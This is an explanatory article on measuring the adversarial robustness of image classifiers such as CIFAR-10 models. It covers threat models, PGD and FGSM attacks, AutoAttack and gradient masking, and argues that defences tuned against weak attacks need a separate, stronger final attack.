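# Tuning Defences Against Weak Attacks and Testing Them Against Strong Ones

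## What does a robustness score measure?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. They usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, each showing one of ten things, such as a horse, a deer or a ship. Ordinary classifiers do very well on it, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 99.5% accuracy for the best.

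When such a classifier correctly labels a photograph "horse", an attacker can usually adjust the brightness of many pixels slightly, each in a carefully chosen direction, to make a second picture that the classifier labels "deer". The second picture is an adversarial example, a term Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes in its definition that the two pictures can seem identical to the human eye.

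The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the model still labelled 51% of them correctly. Crafted changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the average weight has size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each). With m = 0.05 and ε = 8/255, each value adds less than 0.002 on average, but the total is about 4.8, whereas random changes mostly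 cancel out.

### What the attacker may do

An attacker with no limits could simply paint a deer over the horse, so a robustness claim needs a threat model: the stated limits on what an attacker knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the most common CIFAR-10 threat model the goal is any wrong label. The attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, which researchers call white-box access. (With black-box access the attacker can at most send in pictures and look at the answers.)

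The attacker's capability is a perturbation budget, ε, of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by at most 8, so a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Papers call this an ℓ∞ limit, which restricts only the size of the largest single change, however many pixels change.

Researchers chose this budget on the assumption that the attacked picture still shows what it showed before, which is mostly but not always true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model got wrong under attack. They showed the attacked versions to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images, and judged from the answers that 727 no longer fitted their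 labels. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 test images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set is about 90%. The study is small, but it suggests that a score of 100% at 8/255 may be impossible for any classifier, because some of the "errors" are reasonable readings of a changed picture.

### A worst case that nobody can compute

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust models, define the quantity that everyone would like to know. Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for a change and S for the set of changes that the budget allows. Then

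true robust accuracy = the share of test images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S.

An image counts as a failure if even one allowed change makes the model misclassify it. A single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 17 possible positions each, which gives roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 allowed versions, too many for anyone to check. No known shortcut works in general, and Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

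Researchers run an attack, which is a search for a harmful change to an image. Finding one shows that the model is not robust on that image, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, since a harmful change may exist where the attack did not look. The robust accuracy reported in papers is the share of images a model still classifies correctly under a given attack, so it is an upper bound on the true figure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

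The bound can be very loose. The PixelDefend defence had 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-tested it with a stronger attack, which reduced its robust accuracy to less than 10%.

For some models, a mathematical proof, or certificate, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by showing that no allowed change can make the model misclassify certain images. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) has a certified lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound, from attacks, of 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points. The two bounds are usually further apart. Certified bounds are often far below the upper bounds from attacks, especially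 for models that were not trained to be certified. Most CIFAR-10 scores are only upper bounds. The highest score among the 98 models in Bunzel's comparison is 75.28%, and that model's true robust accuracy may be lower.

### Ten images and two attacks

Each attack gives an upper bound, so several attacks give a tighter one if we combine their results image by image. Suppose a classifier faces two attacks on the same ten images. A tick marks a correct label.

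| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| Attack A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
| Worst result per image | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 50% |

Attack B looks weaker overall, but it finds a harmful change for image 5, which attack A missed. The combined score is therefore 50%, lower than the score for either attack alone. Adding a third attack could only turn ticks into crosses, because a known adversarial example still exists when another search fails. Averaging the two scores would give 65%, which is too high because attack A's results already limit the true figure to at most 60%.

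The effect also appears with real models. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence whose designers had reported 58.6% accuracy under attack. They used the four attacks that make up AutoAttack, now a standard test. Individually, the attacks reduced accuracy to 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%. The model classified 29.35% of images correctly under all four attacks.

### How an attack searches

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of a loss function. The loss L(θ, x, y) grows as a model with weights θ gives less probability to the correct label y for an image x. The attacker uses its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, to find whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

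The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, uses this information once:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so FGSM moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, this is the worst allowed change. But a deep network is not linear, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may no longer raise it eight units away.

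Projected gradient descent with k steps (PGD-k) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, give, it starts from a random change δ₀ within the budget and repeats k times:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the change back into the allowed range. With a limit of 8 per value, it sets any change above +8 to +8 and any change below −8 to −8. The table below shows one step for three colour values, with α = 2.

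| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Change so far | +7 | −3 | +1 |
| Gradient at the current image | +0.40 | −0.02 | −1.30 |
| Step (2 × sign) | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Change before projection | +9 | −5 | −1 |
| Change after projection | +8 | −5 | −1 |
| New image | 108 | 145 | 199 |

The projection affects only the first value, which had overshot the budget by one. The second value moves as far as the third, although its gradient is tiny, because the attack ignores the gradient's size. The attacker then computes a new gradient at (108, 145, 199) and continues from that point.

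### Training on the attacker's output

The same search is also the core of the most successful defence. In adversarial training, researchers train a model on adversarial examples made against it during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

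E stands for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs an attack on each, updates the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary training data, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the trainer uses the change that a short attack finds. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used PGD-7 with a step size of 2.

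They then tested the finished network with several attacks. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the group's model and measured an accuracy of 44.04%. These robustness scores differ only because the attacks search for adversarial images differently, so a robust accuracy means little unless you know which attack produced it.

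### What makes an attack weak

The simplest cause of an inflated score is an attack that searches too little. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, to 90.4% when they restarted the 40-step attack from 20 random points, and to 89.3% when they did both. The number of steps alone is still a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stops making progress after a few steps, and that how far it gets depends on the step size.

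A poor loss function can distort a robustness score much more. Attackers usually maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a model is extremely confident, that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model of this kind that had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. Their improved version of PGD reduced accuracy only to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 44.50% with five restarts and a loss that compares the model's raw scores for the different classes. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist.

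The third weakness is that an attack may be designed without knowledge of the model or its defence. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD-7 on a separately trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network and tried the resulting pictures on the original. The original network got 64.2% of them right, compared with 50.0% when the attack used its own gradients. Pictures made on a copy without adversarial training had almost no effect, and the original network got 86.0% of them right. Knowing the weights is not always enough. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack with default settings may fail against a new defence simply because the attack was developed on older ones. They ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

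### Choosing a model before scoring it

A defence also has hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of the network, the learning rate or the budget of the attack used in training. During a run, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the last is not always the best. Because researchers have to choose among these settings and checkpoints, they divide their images into three groups: training data to adjust the weights, validation data to compare the candidates, and test data to produce the score that the paper reports. The highest of many scores is usually due partly to luck, so the winner's score on the images used for choosing tends to be too high. With 1,024 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone.

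Choosing for robustness requires running an attack on the validation data. Goodfellow and colleagues already did this in 2014. Their ordinary validation error on MNIST had levelled off, but their error on adversarial examples was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

By 2020 the procedure had two stages. For each setting, Gowal and colleagues trained two models and measured their robust accuracy throughout training on 1,024 validation images, using PGD-40 as the tuning attack, the one used to compare candidates during development. They kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy from each run, then selected the better of the two. To get the reported robustness, they ran the final attack on that model alone, using the full test set and a mixture of AutoAttack and a further method, with up to 200 steps and 10 restarts. They did not run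 this attack on the discarded checkpoints or the losing run, so the final score would not have shown whether PGD-40 had overestimated or underestimated the robustness of any of them.

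## Why not use the strongest attack at every stage?

Developers have two reasons to keep their strongest attack for the end. It is slow, so tuning with a faster attack saves time. They also want to report a score from an attack that played no part in designing the defence, so they need to tune with a different one, however long either takes to run.

### What each stage costs

Gowal and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, used PGD-10 during training, PGD-40 for selection, and a stronger attack for the final test. The final attack began with AutoPGD, the improved version of PGD in AutoAttack. They ran it for five restarts of 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss, and for another five with a loss based on the model's raw scores. They then ran an attack called MultiTargeted for 10 restarts of 200 steps, for a total of 500 + 500 + 2,000 = 3,000 steps per image.

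| Stage | Gradient steps per image | Images | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 10 | about 10 million (each training image about 200 times) | about 100 million |
| One validation check | 40 | 1,024 | 40,960 |
| Final test | up to 3,000 | 10,000 | up to 30 million |

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use a small example to show why a strong attack needs many restarts. A model has three classes, and the attacker can make it mistake class 0 for class 2, but never for class 1. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient from a random starting point. Half of the starting points lead towards class 1, where the search gets stuck, so two restarts succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted aims each restart at a different wrong class, so two restarts always succeed. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so targeting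 each one once takes nine runs.

The final test takes up to 730 times as many steps as one validation check. The ratio is lower if the test drops images once an attack breaks them. AutoAttack does this, but the 2020 paper doesn't say whether the DeepMind sequence did. The group's best model trained on CIFAR-10 alone withstood the whole sequence on 57.14% of the test images. Each of those images needed all 3,000 steps, so the ratio for that model is at least 418.

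A single final test is practical because it takes less than a third as many attack steps as training the model, but repeating it takes far more computation. Suppose the developers check the model after each of 200 passes through the training data. With PGD-40 on 1,024 images, the checks add about 8 million steps, or 8% of the attack steps in training. With the final sequence on the same images, they would add up to 614 million, six times as many as in training. Using the final sequence inside training would take even more computation. The group's standard network took about 90 minutes to train on 32 of Google's TPU cores. With 3,000 attack steps per image instead of 10, it would take roughly 17 days, and the group trained more than 150 models.

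Attacking fewer images would not solve the problem, because comparisons between checkpoints would be far less precise. One validation check takes 40,960 steps, enough to run the final sequence on about 14 images, and each image would then move the score by seven points. A weaker attack can cover 1,024 images in the same number of steps.

The weaker attack is also nearly as good for comparing candidates if it overestimates their robustness by similar amounts. The group's best model trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 58.22% robust accuracy on the test set under PGD-40 and 57.14% under the final sequence. Its overestimation gap, which is robust accuracy under the tuning attack minus robust accuracy under the final attack, was therefore 1.08 points. If every candidate had the same gap, PGD-40 would rank them correctly. But the gaps vary, and Gowal and colleagues found much larger ones with some training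 losses than with others.

Stronger attacks in training brought only a small benefit. Increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 16 raised robust accuracy under the final sequence from 50.80% to 51.31%. Ten repeat runs with 10 steps had a spread of ±0.23 points, so the gain is probably real, but it required 60% more attack steps.

### Measured times for AutoAttack

Step counts are only a rough guide to how much computation an attack needs, because some attacks do not use gradients. *Less is more?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured the running time of AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a single graphics processor, adding its four attacks one at a time. The results below are for one adversarially trained network. A pass is one run through the network, forwards or backwards, and a gradient step takes two.

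| Attacks run | Images broken | Passes per image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 74 seconds |
| + AutoPGD aimed at chosen classes | 32.2% | 1,440 | 9 minutes |
| + FAB, which looks for the smallest harmful change | 32.2% | 3,290 | 21 minutes |
| + Square, a random search without gradients | 32.2% | 6,683 | 41 minutes |

FAB and Square took more than three quarters of the time and broke no further images. Melis and colleagues conclude that AutoPGD alone is enough for ordinary robust models. They also tested a network with obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defence's design. On that network, Square raised the share of broken images from 75.6% to 86.5%. It makes sense to leave Square out of the repeated checks to save time, but to include it at the end, because a developer doesn't know in advance whether a new defence will obfuscate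 gradients.

Developers also cannot avoid this computation by assuming that attackers will stop after 40 steps. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not artificially limit an attacker's computing power, for example to fewer than several thousand steps. A defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. An attacker may also need to attack only one image, whereas a developer has to attack thousands for each candidate defence.

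### Why testing only the finished model is not enough

The repeated checks are needed because the last checkpoint in adversarial training can be much less robust than an earlier one, whereas in ordinary training the last checkpoint is usually close to the best. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes through the data and measured its robust error (100% minus its robust accuracy) under PGD-10. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after they lowered the learning rate at pass 100, but rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

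Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The network keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on attacked test images. Its error on unaltered test images was 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint and 13.4% at the end, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have kept the less robust model. The developer has to attack the network to find the most robust checkpoint, and has to do so often because the peak is short.

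The choice of checkpoint can matter more than the choice of training method. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement. Rice and colleagues found that this figure came from an early checkpoint. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. An early checkpoint from plain adversarial training, with the same network design and PGD-20 test, had a robust error of 42.3%. Gowal's group later tested both methods with their stronger final sequence of attacks and found TRADES about one percentage point better than plain adversarial training when both stopped early. TRADES therefore does seem to help, but much less than stopping at the right time.

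### An attack that did not shape the defence

Even with unlimited computing power, developers would have a reason to save an attack for the end. Athalye and colleagues require an adaptive attack to come after the defence is completely specified. If the developers then change the defence, the attack must be adapted to the change. Athalye and colleagues compare ending an evaluation with such an attack to evaluating a model on test data.

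The comparison works because choosing between candidates has the same side effect in both cases. The accuracy of a model under an attack is the sum of two shares:

robust accuracy under an attack = true robust accuracy + share of images on which a harmful change exists but the attack misses it

A developer who keeps the highest-scoring setting may have found a more robust model, or just one on which the attack fails more often. After hundreds of trials, some of the winning setting's advantage is likely to come from these attack failures, even if nobody intended it. A final attack that fails on different images can reveal this. If the developer also uses the final attack to choose settings, they will start to select models on which that attack fails too, and will have no independent check left.

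A defence called thermometer encoding shows how large the effect can be. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding jumps from one level to the next, so it has no useful gradient, and its designers built an attack to get around this. They trained and tested the model with this attack, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the designers' attack. They then replaced the jumps with a smooth slope when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. A model adversarially trained without the encoding reached 47% in their tests, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The designers' attack was adaptive, in that they built it for this defence, but they had also trained the model to withstand it.

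The analogy with test data has limits. Test images are a random sample, so we can estimate how far a score on them is likely to be from the score on new images. Nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks, so a score under one attack has no margin of error for untried attacks. However, adding the tuning attack to the final test can only tighten the bound, whereas mixing validation images into a test set would spoil it.

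### Separate images, separate attacks

The final test is not independent if developers make choices using the test images or the final attack. Rice and colleagues measured the effect of using the test images to pick the best checkpoint, as many researchers had done, including themselves in their first experiments. They trained a smaller network and set aside 1,000 training images for validation. The checkpoint chosen on those images had 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test set itself.

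The 0.2-point difference is well within the chance variation for 10,000 images, so picking the checkpoint on the test set barely inflated the score. This is possibly in part because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are similar, so the best score owes less to luck than it would in a comparison of many different defences. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the checkpoint is selected with one attack and tested with another, because Rice and colleagues used PGD-10 for both.

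Changing the attack had a much larger effect on another of their models. They had reported about 58% robust accuracy for it, but Croce and Hein measured 53.42% with AutoAttack. This drop of 4.6 points is more than 20 times the difference from changing the images. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reusing an attack, because the two differences come from different networks and the drop reflects the weakness of PGD as well as any selection. It does suggest that a separate validation set gives little protection if the attack is too weak.

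Under the DeepMind protocol, Gowal and colleagues chose a checkpoint using different images and a different attack from those in the final test, but they didn't keep this separation when choosing the ingredients of their best model. They compared activation functions, ways of averaging the weights and proportions of extra training data by their scores on the test set under the final sequence of attacks. They then combined the ingredients that had scored well into a new model and tested it with the same sequence on the same images, so by the standard of the test-data analogy, they had used the final attack for tuning.

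The resulting bias is probably small compared with the improvement. The new model had 65.88% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 6.35 points more than the best earlier one. On CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes, the same settings raised the best robust accuracy from 28.42% to 36.88%, and luck with the CIFAR-10 test images can't explain that gain. However, both tests used AutoAttack, so they don't rule out a weakness that it misses.

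### The same procedure in 2025

Researchers still use different attacks at different stages. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, used PGD-20 on 1,024 validation images to choose checkpoints, AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss to choose settings, and AutoAttack for the final test. They wanted to know which parts of two training methods make a CIFAR-10 classifier robust. Both methods try to increase the margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the model's prediction changes. The simple method estimates the margin from the gradient at the original image. The complex one, DyART, searches for that nearest point and computes more accurately how the margin depends on the weights.

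The table gives test-set accuracy for the settings with the best results under AutoPGD.

| Training method | AutoPGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 14.29% | 0% |
| + a period of ordinary training first | 27.64% | 0% |
| + a much heavier penalty for small margins | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 33.52% | 33.24% |

If Brooks and colleagues had stopped after AutoPGD, they would have reported that an improved version of the simple method beat DyART by almost 16 points. Under AutoAttack, DyART came out ahead. But this final attack only corrected the score of the 49.26% model. The team did not run it on the settings they had discarded, and one with a lower AutoPGD score might have been more robust.

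The paper's conclusions do not fully take the AutoAttack results into account. Brooks and colleagues recommend a period of ordinary training as a simple way to increase robustness. Their only evidence is that it almost doubled accuracy under AutoPGD, the attack used for tuning. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 0% with or without it.

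## How can a model withstand a weak attack without being robust?

Brooks and colleagues scored one model at 49.26% under AutoPGD and 0.13% under AutoAttack. Almost every image had a harmful change within the budget, but AutoPGD missed about half of them. A common cause of gaps this large is gradient masking, where the model's gradients give the attack little or no help. Developers can introduce masking, often by accident, when they add a component with no useful gradient to a defence. It can also develop during training in an ordinary network, especially if the training uses a weak attack.

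### A rounding step that stops the search

Suppose a developer tries to remove small changes to a picture by rounding each colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the picture reaches a classifier. For simplicity, the picture has only three values. The classifier adds the first and third rounded values, subtracts the second, and answers "deer" if the score is above 175 and "horse" otherwise. The attacker may change each value by up to 8.

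| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 103 | 147 | 203 | | |
| Original after rounding | 100 | 150 | 200 | 150 | horse |
| Attacked image | 111 | 139 | 211 | | |
| Attacked after rounding | 110 | 140 | 210 | 180 | deer |

An adversarial example exists, but FGSM cannot find it. Raising the first value from 103 to 104 leaves the rounded value at 100, so neither the score nor the loss changes. The same is true of the other two values, so the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is also zero, so FGSM returns the original image and the evaluation counts it as robust. PGD would stay at the original image for 2,000 steps. A random starting point would give the right answer by luck about one time in 19, but a real image has thousands of values, and random changes to them mostly cancel out.

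The attacker can solve the problem by ignoring the rounding step when computing the gradient. The gradient of the score is then +1, −1 and +1, and a single FGSM step produces the attacked image in the table. The attacker still runs the full classifier, including the rounding step, to check that the label has changed.

### Masking by design

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three types of obfuscated gradients. One type is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong, usually because the output of part of the defence changes in jumps instead of smoothly. The rounding step causes shattered gradients, and so does compressing the picture as a JPEG file before classifying it.

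Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they process a picture. One such defence scales the picture to a random size and adds a blank border of random width. A gradient computed for one size and border may be wrong for the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long chain of computations before it classifies the picture. Computing the gradient means multiplying the slopes of all the stages. Over 100 stages, a slope of 0.9 at each stage shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a slope of 1.1 makes it about 14,000 times larger. PixelDefend has such a chain because it first uses a generative model of typical pictures to make the picture more typical.

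### Nine defences from one conference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers for 2018 that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues re-tested each defence under its own threat model and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The table compares some of the results. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

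| Defence | Type of masking | Images | Original accuracy under attack | Re-tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| JPEG compression and other transformations (the strongest) | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, with an ordinary classifier | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
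| Adversarial training with PGD | None | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Two defences did not rely on masking. One was adversarial training, whose score held up. The other was cascade adversarial training, a variant that needs less computation, which had 15% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget. Its original evaluation had used a strong attack and reported almost the same figure.

Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of the network's internal units at random each time it processes a picture. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 0%.

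Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence, replaces an MNIST digit with the most similar digit that a generative model can produce. It kept 55% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure how well its central idea protects images. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that the generative model could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would have passed on unchanged. The actual defence is imperfect at finding the most similar digit, and its errors disrupted the attack.

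Replacing the gradient works because many of these defences have to leave the picture recognisable. If a defence's output stays close to its input, then changing the input by several units must change the output in roughly the same way, whatever the defence's slope at any one point. The classifier's gradient, computed without the defence, therefore points in roughly the right direction. Because it is inexact, an attack often needs more steps than it would with a true gradient, but the errors of single steps matter less over a long search.

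Averaging works for a different reason. Against a random defence, the attacker needs a picture that fools most of the random arrangements, so the aim is to raise the average loss. Writing t for a random transformation and f for the output that the attacker wants to change,

∇E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate it by averaging the gradients from a sample of random draws. The designers of random resizing had attacked their defence with a small, fixed set of arrangements and dismissed a larger sample as computationally impossible. Their pictures fooled the classifier under those arrangements but often failed under new ones. Athalye and colleagues drew from the full range of arrangements, and their attack succeeded on every image, even when they counted only pictures that the classifier got wrong ten times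 out of ten.

### The same network with different gradients

Masking does not require a special component. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained the same small CIFAR-10 network once with ordinary training and once with reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a label and training makes correct guesses more likely. Neither method used adversarial examples.

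| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with 250 steps | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| AutoPGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 11.96% |
| PGD pictures made on an ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

Results can be compared between the two columns but not between rows, because the attacks had different budgets. Reinforcement learning gave a lead of 51 points under PGD and almost none under the other attacks. On the ordinary network, successive PGD gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). On the network trained with reinforcement learning, the cosine was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the previous one, and even 250 steps did not make up for this.

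Zou and colleagues argue that the effect is still useful when combined with adversarial training. The combination had 32.41% accuracy under Square, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. Masking cannot easily explain that gain, because Square does not use gradients. But for reinforcement learning alone, the pictures made on an ordinary network show that there were adversarial examples the weak attack missed.

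### Training against a single step

Adversarial training with FGSM takes much less computation than with PGD, because it computes only one attack gradient per image. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested it on ImageNet and found that the attack made photographs easier for the trained network to classify. The network classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but 88.7% of photographs that FGSM had altered by up to 8 units per value.

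Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM shifts every value in a direction that depends on the correct label, so the pattern of shifts contains information about the label. A network that trains on millions of such pictures can learn to recognise the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took several steps, probably because the patterns are then less predictable. Label leaking had also occurred with the 2014 MNIST classifier of Goodfellow's group, but on only 79 of 10,000 images, too few for anyone to notice at the time.

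*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), which introduced cascade adversarial training, reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct label. It suggests that, after single-step training, a step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it. If so, label leaking is a natural result of training against single-step attacks, and changing the attack's label would not reliably prevent it.

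Removing the leak still did not make the ImageNet network robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained another version against a single-step attack that moves each image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. This attack does not need the correct label.

| Attack, up to 8 units per value | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
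| Ten steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Ten steps away from the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

Adversarial training added 47 points under the attack used in training, but under the ten-step attacks it added about one point in one case and lost three in the other.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why this can happen. True adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst allowed change. Single-step training replaces that change with the output of a quick attack, x_adv, and solves

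min over θ of E[ L(θ, x_adv, y) ]

The attack computes x_adv from the network's own gradient, so x_adv also depends on the weights θ. Training can therefore reduce the loss in two ways. It can make every allowed change harmless:

L(θ, x_adv, y) ≈ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

Or it can bend the loss around each image so that a single step goes in a poor direction, while worse changes remain elsewhere:

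L(θ, x_adv, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss is low in both cases, so it does not favour the robust solution. Tramèr and colleagues tested which solution an ImageNet network from Kurakin's group had learned. The network misclassified 26.6% of images under the single-step attack with a budget of 16/256. When they used half of the budget for a random step and the other half for a gradient step, the error rate rose to 64.8%, although the attack still computed only one gradient. Two gradient steps gave 58.3%, so close to the original image, the network's gradient was less useful to the attack than a random direction.

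The adversarially trained network had also made the attack weaker in general. Another, undefended network misclassified 31.1% of the single-step pictures made on this network, compared with 39.2% of those made on an ordinary version of it. If the adversarially trained network had only learned to resist strong attacks, pictures made on it should not have been easier for other networks to classify.

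### Catastrophic overfitting

These results gave single-step training a bad reputation, but Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that small changes could make it work. They started FGSM from a random point within the budget instead of the original image. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-50 with 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Minutes to train |
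|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

FGSM training with a step of 10/255 came within five points of PGD-7's robust accuracy in less than a fifth of the time, but a step of 16/255 produced a model with no robustness. This failure cannot be detected from accuracy on unaltered images, because the two models with 0% robust accuracy did at least as well on them as the others.

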